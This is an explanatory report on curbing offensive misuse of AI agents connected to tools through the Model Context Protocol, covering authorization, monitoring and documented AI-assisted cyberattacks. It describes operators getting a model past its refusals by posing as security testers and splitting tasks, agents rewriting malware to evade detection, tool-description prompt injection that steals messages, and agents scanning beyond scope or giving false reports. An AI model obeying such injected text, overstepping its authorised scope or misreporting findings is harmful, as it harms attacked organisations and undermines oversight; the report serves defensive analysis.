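# Limiting offensive misuse of AI tool-connecting protocols: access controls, monitoring, usage policies and protocol design

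## How AI agents reach tools, and why the same tool call can be lawful or criminal

An AI agent is a language model, which produces only text, joined to software that turns the text into actions such as reading files, querying a database, sending an email or running a program. The agent then chooses its next step based on the result. Since late 2024, the usual way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data has been the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

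Agents can operate security software this way, including network scanners, password testers and programs that exploit known flaws. These tools are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A company's security staff run them to find weaknesses before anyone else does, and intruders run them to break in. Offensive misuse means using an AI agent and its tools to break into, steal from or damage systems without their owners' permission. Software companies, employers and governments all have some ways to limit it, but each sees only part of what an agent does.

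### One tool call, from request to result

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. The server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own computer or on the internet. The host creates a component called a client to maintain the connection to each server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives most of the responsibility to the host, which holds the full conversation, controls which connections are allowed and handles the user's consent. Servers should get only the information they need. That protects privacy, but it also means that the operator of a scanner server may never learn why anyone wanted the scan.

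Suppose a user types a request to check which services are open on the machine at the address 203.0.113.10, and the host has a connection to a server that offers a network scanner. (The scanner here is invented; the message format is the real one, from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).) The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server answers with the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host puts these descriptions in front of the model along with the user's request. The model picks the scanner and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the tool call, a structured message that asks the server to run a named tool:

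```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "scan_ports",
    "arguments": { "target": "203.0.113.10", "ports": "1-1024" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
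}
```

The most important line is `arguments`, which holds the scan's inputs. The `_meta` block gives the protocol version and the client software, so it identifies a program but not a person. The server then runs the scan entirely inside its own process, with whatever credentials it holds (*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, 2026). The result, perhaps a line of text listing three open ports, goes back through the client to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call.

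The protocol's maintainers recommend that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol doesn't prescribe a particular way of asking for approval. The host would show the prompt, so anyone who writes their own host can leave it out. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the specification's warning that "tools represent arbitrary code execution" and the documentation's note that a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. Such a server can do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard.

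### Origin, adoption and governance

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers, and Anthropic released it as open source on November 25 of that year. According to Olvera's *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), it was originally meant only to let Claude's desktop application reach local files and simple tools. User authentication came later. The protocol spread because it saved developers from writing a new connection for every pairing of an agent and a tool, since one MCP server works with any host that supports the standard. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the code editor Cursor had all adopted it, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

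Growth since then has been steep. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of the official development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, against about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that actual tool calls also rose, with those from ChatGPT users reaching 98 times their January level by August 2026. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed over 950 servers in July, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

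The kinds of tools agents use have also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, classified 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, "action" tools, which change something outside the model instead of only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated usage. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole computer or browser. The usage estimates are based on downloads, so they exclude private servers and don't measure how often tools were called.

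Anthropic no longer governs the protocol alone. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that houses many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) with MCP among its founding projects. Its top-tier members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Nalley (2026) wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* as chair of its governing board. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 member organisations as of October 22, 2026, and that its newest members included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The foundation maintains the protocol's published specification and the accompanying software. It does not license users, and nobody needs its approval to write a host or a server.

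### The same scan from an administrator and an intruder

A computer offers its services on numbered ports, and a port scanner tries the numbers one after another and notes which answer. Suppose the call shown above comes from an administrator at the company that owns 203.0.113.10. The administrator wants to find a forgotten service before someone exploits it, which is ordinary good practice. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organisations to scan their own networks regularly for insecure or unauthorised MCP servers.

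An intruder with no connection to the company could make the same request, using the same host program and scanner. The message and the resulting list of open ports would be identical, but the intruder could use the list to find a way in. Countries differ on whether a scan alone is an offence. It is much clearer that an offence has occurred if the intruder's next call tries stolen passwords or runs an exploit, although the two senders' messages could again be identical.

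The same tool call can be lawful or criminal depending on whether the target's owner has given permission, and MCP defines no field for that permission. A call contains the tool's name, its inputs and some details about the client software. A remote server may also require a token, though authorization is optional in MCP. The token shows that the server's operator lets the caller use the scanner, but the owner of the scanned machine has no part in that exchange.

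A tool's author can require every caller to include a reference to a written permission, but an intruder can type whatever the schema accepts. This field would only help if the server checked it against a record that the caller could not forge, such as a signed testing contract or a list of addresses that a customer has proved it owns.

This makes it hard to write a good rule based on the tool alone. A provider that allows scanners for everybody also allows them for intruders. If it blocks them for everybody, administrators lose a tool that the NSA tells them to use, while an intruder whose agent can run code can have the model write a port scanner, which is a short program. Stein distinguishes narrow tools, such as password crackers, from general-purpose tools for executing code. Attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign used the general-purpose kind.

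Rules work better when they draw on more than the tool's name, but some organisations have far more of the information needed to write them. The administrator's employer knows which addresses it owns, so it can limit its agents' scans to those addresses and nearly always be right. A company that serves an AI model to millions of customers doesn't know which addresses each customer owns, so it has to infer permission from who the customer is, what else they have asked for and what the agent did before the scan. Tool names are still useful in aggregate. Stein suggests that wide adoption of password-cracking tools would be an early signal of changing criminal capabilities, even though a single download proves little about the person behind it.

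### Three cases that need different controls

An attacker who runs their own agent and tools operates the host and the server, and is also the user who approves the tool calls. Confirmation prompts therefore offer no protection, and neither do restrictions that the attacker would have to install. The attacker does not control the target's defences, or the model if a company serves it over the internet. The most important safeguards here are the model provider's customer checks and monitoring, backed by criminal law.

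When an attacker takes over someone else's agent, the agent works from inside an honest organisation, with valid credentials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has asked industry for advice on agents that are open to "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits" (CAISI, 2026). The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. Text in the malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into handing over the user's messages without notice or approval. In the scanner example, a planted instruction on a web page might make the administrator's agent scan another company. Limiting what the agent can reach would help, and in this case the organisation that runs the agent has every reason to impose those limits. Verifying the administrator's identity would not help, because the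 calls do come from the administrator's account.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. If the administrator asks for a scan of one machine, the agent may find a link from there to a supplier's system and scan that too. It has then left the scope of the test, which is the set of systems a tester may touch. MeriTalk quotes CAISI's concern that "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat", including models that pursue misaligned objectives. Agents can also do harm by mistake, and Stein cites agents in production that deleted live databases. In these cases, no person has a bad purpose for a provider to detect. A network rule that blocks the supplier's addresses works whatever the agent was trying to do, if someone set it up before the task began.

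Stein groups hijacking and deliberate criminal use under "misuse" and treats mistakes and misalignment separately. This grouping by intent is sensible but too coarse for choosing controls, because a hijacked agent's owner will cooperate with a safeguard that a criminal will remove.

### Who can see or stop a call

A control point is a place in the chain from user to target where someone can see, refuse or record an action. One example is a gateway, a program that an organisation puts between its agents and their tool servers to log tool calls and apply rules to them.

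| Control point | Who operates it | What the operator can see | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Maintainers under the Agentic AI Foundation | No live traffic; they decide which fields a message must carry | Every actual call |
| Tool server | A software company, an employer or the attacker | Tool name, inputs, any token, and what the tool did | The rest of the conversation and calls to other servers |
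| Gateway | The organisation that runs the agents | Calls to all the servers behind it, and the employee or agent making them if it requires a login | Tools that agents reach by another route |
| Model provider | The company that serves the model | The user's requests, tool descriptions, chosen calls and returned results | What happens inside the server; everything, if the user runs a model privately |
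| Government | Regulators, security agencies and police | Public tools, download figures, and what companies report or must hand over | Most live traffic and private tools |

The model provider sees more than the operator of any single tool. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes how existing implementations place tool descriptions, user input and tool outputs together in the model's context, the text it works from. The provider therefore receives the context around a scan, including any explanation the customer gives for it, while the scanner's operator does not. That explanation may be false, and the target's owner is not there to contradict it.

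The protocol's July 2026 revision made gateways easier to build. Calls over the web must now carry the tool's name in a separate header, so a gateway can act on it without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). A server's author can also choose inputs to be copied into headers. If a scanner's author did this with the target address, the administrator's employer could refuse scans of any address outside its own network.

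Calls that can be seen are not always recorded. In May 2026, before that revision, the NSA found that many implementations kept minimal logs or none, and that the protocol left it to implementers to tie a session to an identity. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told Olvera that if a company's 100,000 employees all used agents, the result would be a "total disaster" for tracing who did what.

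Governments have the most distant view of tool use, but it is somewhat useful. Stein's count of public tools fed into a trial project with the UK's financial authorities, which tracked tools that let agents move money. The same method could track the spread of public hacking tools, but it could not show whether an administrator or an intruder was using them.

### Whether anyone has issued an access standard

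An access standard is a rule that sets who may use which model or tool, for what purpose, what evidence is required and what record must be kept. For the scanner, it might allow a tester with a verified identity to scan the addresses named in a signed contract, and require the server to log every call.

No body appears to have issued such a standard for MCP or any other tool-connecting protocol as of early December 2026. MCP's own authorization rules cover only whether a given client may call a given server. The NSA's document advises organisations that adopt MCP, mostly on protecting themselves. In February 2026, NIST's draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), invited comment on which standards for agents' identity and access exist or are emerging. In October the Agentic AI Foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert,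 said that its members were asking how agents authenticate and who is accountable when one acts on their behalf. Answers to those questions would establish who is behind the scan of 203.0.113.10. A standard would still need to let the owner of that address record consent and let a server check it before the scan starts.

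## What attackers have done with tool-connected AI

The best-documented attack to run through MCP is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them.

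### How GTG-1002 divided the work

The group built its attack framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to several copies of the agent. MCP servers connected the agents to their tools, most of which were open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of the code the group wrote itself was for these connections. Some of its servers let an agent run commands on a remote machine or operate a browser.

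Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and by giving Claude tasks small enough to look routine.

People still made the main decisions. They approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of which data to steal. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. At its peak, the framework sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

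Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company bases this on the tempo and volume of requests but gives no formula, and the security researcher who blogs as mbgsec asked whether it had counted lines of code or the importance of the work. The AI's share depends a good deal on the measure. In Anthropic's two worked examples, humans accounted for at most 14% of the time and perhaps as little as 1%. None of these figures includes building the framework. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said that people did it. Klein also guessed that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. His estimate is also rough, but it describes the change better than the percentage does, because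 the campaign still had human operators, who could handle many more targets.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. Some listed credentials that did not work, and others presented public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check every claimed result. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Where each control point could have acted

GTG-1002 ran both the host and the MCP servers, so approval prompts, gateways and stricter protocol rules would have done little to hinder it. The developers of the open-source tools had published their code and could not see who was running it.

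Anthropic could have asked for proof when the operators said they worked for security firms. It could also have refused individual requests, although the operators had designed each one to look harmless. It eventually detected the attack because account activity, taken as a whole, showed a sustained operation, but by then some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

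The targets could have defended themselves without knowing that an AI was involved. Requiring a second factor at login makes a stolen password much less useful, and limiting how much one account can export slows the theft of a database. Governments were the last to become involved, when Anthropic passed information to the authorities, but criminal law can do little against attackers sponsored by their own state.

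### What outsiders could check

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* says these are the main details missing from Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf ones for which detections already existed. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it.

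That reply answers part of the complaint, since some defenders did get the indicators, but the public still cannot verify what happened. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, follows Anthropic's account and adds no separate evidence. The account therefore rests on one company, which also sells the model. It is still fairly credible, partly because it includes details that embarrass the company and partly because others have since reported similar attacks.

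Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model when it could build its own, and speculated that it wanted to be seen. If other state groups use private models, monitoring by the model's provider, which caught GTG-1002, will not detect them.

### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. They are a subset of the accounts banned, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the behaviour described to ATT&CK, MITRE's standard list of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

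Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Adding them meant the researchers could still flag a person who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

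Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so the typical attacker was not using the model for a wider range of work, but the kind of work changed. Requests to develop malware and other capabilities fell by 12%, while account discovery, which usually means the attacker is already inside a network, rose by 8.9%. The researchers concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

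Most of these people were still using AI to prepare. About 69% asked for help developing capabilities, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used the model for lateral movement, moving from one machine in a victim's network to others. Those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk among the techniques.

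About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, an agentic coding tool. Use of the tool did not help identify the dangerous users, because people who used only the chat interface had much the same risk profiles as those who used only the coding agent.

### Why the sequence of steps matters more than the tool

The number of techniques an account used was a poor predictor of its risk. The correlation between the two was 0.27, so the count accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its agents chained ordinary steps into a whole operation and decided what to do next as they went.

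Logging in to remote machines and using valid accounts were among the techniques most over-represented among the highest-risk accounts. Administrators routinely do both, so a ban on remote login would block legitimate work, as a ban on scanners would. Some plainly suspicious behaviour, such as hiding from security software, appeared about equally often among high-risk and low-risk accounts, so a list of such techniques would not separate the two groups either.

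A provider can learn more from a sequence of actions than from any single step, as when an agent scans a network it has never seen, finds a password there, tries it on twenty machines and then copies a customer database. But a hired penetration tester may do nearly all of this with the client's written agreement, so the provider still has to find out whether anyone gave permission. It also has to connect the steps, which is harder when an attacker divides them among sessions or accounts.

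The argument is also partly circular. Anthropic designed the score to include how much the model contributed, so an attacker who lets agents run the operation will tend to score highly. The lateral movement result shows that individual techniques have some value as evidence. But the study does undermine counting techniques, or banning tools by name, as a way to find the worst attackers.

### What a sample of caught accounts cannot show

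The study includes only attackers who were caught, so it misses those who fooled the detectors, used another company's model or ran one privately. More careful attackers are probably the most likely to be missing. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes suspected activity by a China-linked group that installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no model provider would see the group's prompts.

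Choosing accounts with plenty of detail may also have skewed the sample. A long session with a coding agent leaves a fuller record than a few questions to a chatbot, which could have pushed up the 80% figure for Claude Code. That figure is also not a count of MCP attacks, since Claude Code can run commands and edit files without an MCP server. Without knowing what share of Anthropic's honest customers use Claude Code, nobody can tell from this study whether attackers favour it more than other people do.

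The study does not give how many accounts Anthropic banned in total or how many attacks succeeded. The rise from 33% to 56% is a change in the mix of known offenders, and it could have happened whether the total number of attackers rose, fell or stayed the same.

### From states to criminals and lone operators

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It traces the way of working seen in GTG-1002 through every class of attacker it investigated. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. These are the main cyber cases:

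| Case | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | A Russian state-linked espionage actor | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | In one theft, login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours |
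| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

GTG-20006, a skilled group that public reporting links to the Russian hacking group known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI at nearly every stage of its operations, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most of its targets had some connection with Ukraine or with military drones. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, modified and retested it until it went undetected. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In one intrusion the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

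Defenders have long relied on new detections to slow attackers down, because somebody has to rewrite the malware. GTG-20006 sharply reduced the time needed to do that. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for this and several other cases, as its critics had asked in 2025, but indicators tied to particular files quickly lose their value against an attacker who can rewrite malware this fast.

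The lone activist better illustrates how far the method has spread. This person ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid AI service. Like some of the criminals, the activist used a publicly available attack framework and did not have to write one. It has also become easier to automate the checking that took up so much of GTG-1002's time. GTG-50020's workflow re-tested its agents' findings before adding them to a report, so false claims were less likely to reach the operator.

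Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so the degree of automation is not a good measure of the damage.

### Evidence from other companies and from governments

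AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a similar attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker had limited skills and used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools. They got in mostly through weak passwords on devices left exposed to the internet. When a target had patched its systems or closed the relevant ports, the attacker usually failed and moved on.

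This is the strongest evidence that basic defences still work against AI-assisted intruders, at least unskilled ones. AWS published two network addresses but cautioned that such indicators were of limited use, because the attacker relied on legitimate open-source tools that security testers also run. Publishing indicators from GTG-1002 might likewise have helped outsiders verify that disputed story more than it helped defenders catch the next attacker.

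Google's threat intelligence group has reported cases that more closely resemble GTG-1002. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked actor that used agentic security tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running record of its findings and switched between tools based on its own reasoning. In September, according to SiliconANGLE, Google added a criminal case in which a multi-agent framework collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google said at the time that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

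By mid-November Google was using stronger language, as in the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that attackers were now using agents to scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack on it, all without human involvement. Yet the threat level Google announced, "Stage 5", means that AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. GTG-1002 would have met that description a year earlier. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks exploit known, unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, but without groundbreaking methods.

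OpenAI's reports are less alarming. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly scams and covert influence campaigns, and none is a network intrusion. Both reports are older than most of the cases above. They also differ from Anthropic's account less than they seem to, since Anthropic too says that the attackers in its cases used familiar methods. Familiar methods can still do far more damage when one person can use them on forty targets at once.

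As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published its own findings on GTG-1002 or a count of attacks that used tool-connected AI. The available evidence establishes that states, criminals and individuals all attack this way, but nobody has shown what share of intrusions these attacks account for. Victims can't easily measure that share, because a scan looks much the same to them whether a person or an AI agent started it. Amazon could describe an attacker's use of AI in such detail only because the attacker had left the plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

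## What the protocol can enforce: authorization, identity and risk labels

MCP's authorization rules matter most when the server is on the internet and controls something valuable, such as a company's files or a paid scanning service. Suppose a security company hosts the scanner from the earlier example, and the administrator's AI application has never connected to it.

### How a client gets a token

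MCP relies on OAuth, a widely used framework that lets people give an application limited access to an account without giving it their password. The application receives an access token instead, a string of characters that it sends with each request. A separate program, the authorization server, logs the user in and issues the token. The security company can run this program itself or rely on another organisation's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps:

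1. The client sends its request without a token. The scanner's server refuses it with error code 401 and can include the address of a metadata document. It should also name the scope the client needs, meaning the set of actions that the token will permit.
2. The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that the security company trusts, and looks up the details of the one it will use.
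3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred method is to give a web address where the client's developer has published a description of the program.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request contains a hash of the secret (a scrambled form that nobody can reverse), the scope, and the address of the scanner's server. The administrator logs in and approves.
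5. The authorization server returns a code through the browser. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for a token, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
6. The client repeats its first request with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request.

To guard against impersonation in step 2, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard an authorization server's details if they contain a different name from the one the client used to find them.

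On every call, the scanner's server must check that the token is valid and meant only for this server. If the token doesn't cover the requested action, the server should return error 403 and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for wider permission. If servers skipped the check on a token's destination, a malicious server that received a token could use it at a different server that trusts the same login system. Dissanayaka (2026) describes this exploit in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* and considers it the most common one in working systems. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements, tying a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it.

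Dissanayaka also points out that OAuth records the user's consent once, when the user grants the token, although the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Under OAuth, an administrator who approves the scanner on Monday has also approved whatever the agent scans on Friday. The token might permit "run scans" without limiting whose machines, so an agent with a valid token could scan machines outside the security test.

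### What is mandatory and what is optional

Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that communicate over the web "should" follow the steps above ("should" in a technical specification means a strong recommendation). Servers that exchange messages directly with a program on the same computer "should not" follow them, and instead take their credentials from the computer's settings.

If an operator chooses to use authorization, the Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to publish its metadata, check each token and refuse tokens meant for other services. The client must name the server it wants the token for. The rules for tools are less clear. Every tool server must "implement proper access controls" and limit the rate of calls, but the specification doesn't define what counts as proper. It recommends, but doesn't require, human approval and logging of tool use by clients.

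Even a "must" in the standard only defines what counts as compliant, and nobody inspects the servers that people write. The maintainers have more influence over their official development kits, which most developers prefer to writing their own. Since the July revision, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until it has a matching test. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement says the maintainers score the official kits against the same tests. This helps honest developers avoid mistakes, but an attacker can edit the kits because they are open source.

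### What the July 2026 revision changed

The biggest change was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client opened a connection with a handshake, and the server could give it a session number to send with every later call. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the session number. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of a server can answer it. The main purpose was to make large services easier to run.

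For the hosted scanner, the start of a call might now look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: scan_ports
Mcp-Param-Target: 203.0.113.10
```

These headers must include the method and tool name. The last line appears only if the scanner's author has marked the target address for copying. Servers must reject a request whose headers and body don't match. Otherwise, a client could name a harmless tool in the header, where a gateway would read it, and call the scanner in the body.

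Removing sessions has mixed effects on security. An intruder can no longer take over a connection by stealing a session number. But some servers still need to connect one call with the next, for example to keep a browser window open, so they give the client an identifier to send back. If such a server has no authentication, anyone who obtains the identifier can use it. Investigators also lose a simple way to group an agent's calls into a sequence. The revision sets standard names for tracing fields that can link a request in the host to the tool call and whatever follows it. These fields work better than session numbers, but only if operators turn them on.

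The revision also made six changes to authorization. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* pairs each one with the failure it prevents. Two stop attacks. A client must now check the name of the authorization server that answered it, so that a malicious server can't get the client to hand over an authorization code issued by a legitimate one. It must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server. The other four mostly help legitimate programs connect, for instance by stopping login systems from rejecting desktop applications. None of the six addresses misuse by a properly logged-in user.

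The check on names is also limited, because authorization servers "should" include their name in the response but don't have to. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a future version.

The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, and the July 2026 text still lets operators use no authorization. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a preview of the release candidate, therefore overstates the change when it describes OAuth 2.1 as a new requirement.

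### Access that an employer manages

Under the ordinary flow, each employee decides which servers to connect to, and the employer's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, may have no record of the connection. The IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2025), a draft internet standard, lets the identity provider control which applications can connect to each other.

MCP adopted the idea in an optional extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, which lets a company's IT or security team set access rules for MCP servers in one place. When the administrator signs in at work, the AI application asks the identity provider for a signed statement that this employee may use the scanner. The application then exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token at the scanner's authorization server, with no separate approval page. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the extension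 became stable in June 2026, shortly before the main revision. The login company Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic built it into Claude. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, offered its version as a private beta.

An employer could use this to give only its security team access to the scanner, and to cut off people who leave. That would reduce misuse by insiders and by anyone who has taken over an ordinary employee's account. However, the identity provider approves only the connection, and individual calls do not pass through it. A security team member whose agent follows a planted instruction would still have a valid token.

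### The NSA's findings, checked against the July revision

The NSA published its assessment in May 2026, when the November 2025 version was current. The maintainers locked the text of the new revision on May 21, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to the assessment. It still fixed some of the problems the agency found.

| NSA finding, May 2026 | Position after the July revision | Result |
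|---|---|---|
| **Access control.** The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity. Many servers have no authentication, and the protocol has no way to exchange permissions based on a person's role. | Sessions are gone. Where an operator uses authorization, every request carries a token, and the server may show each caller only the tools its scopes permit. Authorization remains optional, and there are no standard roles. | Partly closed |
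| **Approvals.** The protocol can't enforce consent. A server that a user already trusts can often change its tools without new approval. | A server should announce that its list of tools has changed if the client has asked for such notices. The client doesn't have to ask the user again. | Open |
| **Tokens.** The protocol sets no rules for when tokens expire, or for replacing and revoking them. A thief can reuse valid credentials. | Clients must check issuers and keep credentials separate, and the text now explains how to renew tokens. It sets no maximum lifetime and no duty to revoke. | Partly closed |
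| **Logging.** The protocol leaves audit records to developers, and many keep little or nothing. | Tracing fields have standard names. Logging of tool calls is still only a recommendation. | Open |
| **Message integrity.** The protocol relies on encrypted connections and can't detect altered or repeated messages. | The list of changes includes no signatures and no expiry times for messages. | Open |

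The revision also deprecates MCP's own logging feature, which sent messages from a server to its client and was never an audit trail. The maintainers recommend replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a common open-source system for monitoring software. The NSA's document goes further and recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved. Those logs would let the administrator's employer show afterwards who had scanned what.

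The approvals gap is the most serious remaining gap. In the WhatsApp demonstration the NSA describes, the malicious server offered a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. The July text would allow the same trick. A client could compare each description with the one the user approved, but the text doesn't require it to.

The maintainers have chosen to leave most of the gaps remaining after the revision to others. The NSA quotes the documentation's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is true of consent, since a specification can't make a person read a prompt, but it is less convincing for token lifetimes and message signatures, which other standards specify.

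### Four labels for what a tool does

A tool's description can include annotations, short labels that describe its behaviour. MCP has had them since March 2025. A Model Context Protocol blog post explains the four that concern risk and the default value a client should assume for any that the tool's author leaves out. The last column below applies the four annotations to the port scanner.

| Label | Meaning | Default | Honest value for a port scanner |
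|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Yes |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | Yes | No |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Yes |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems | Yes | Yes |

The defaults are set for the worst case, so a client that follows them will treat an unlabelled tool as one that might delete files. Clients most often use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. A host might run a read-only tool automatically and show a warning before running a destructive one.

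That works badly for security tools. An ordinary web search would have the same four values as the port scanner. The labels describe damage to the user's own environment, and a scan does none. It could harm somebody else later, when the intruder uses the results.

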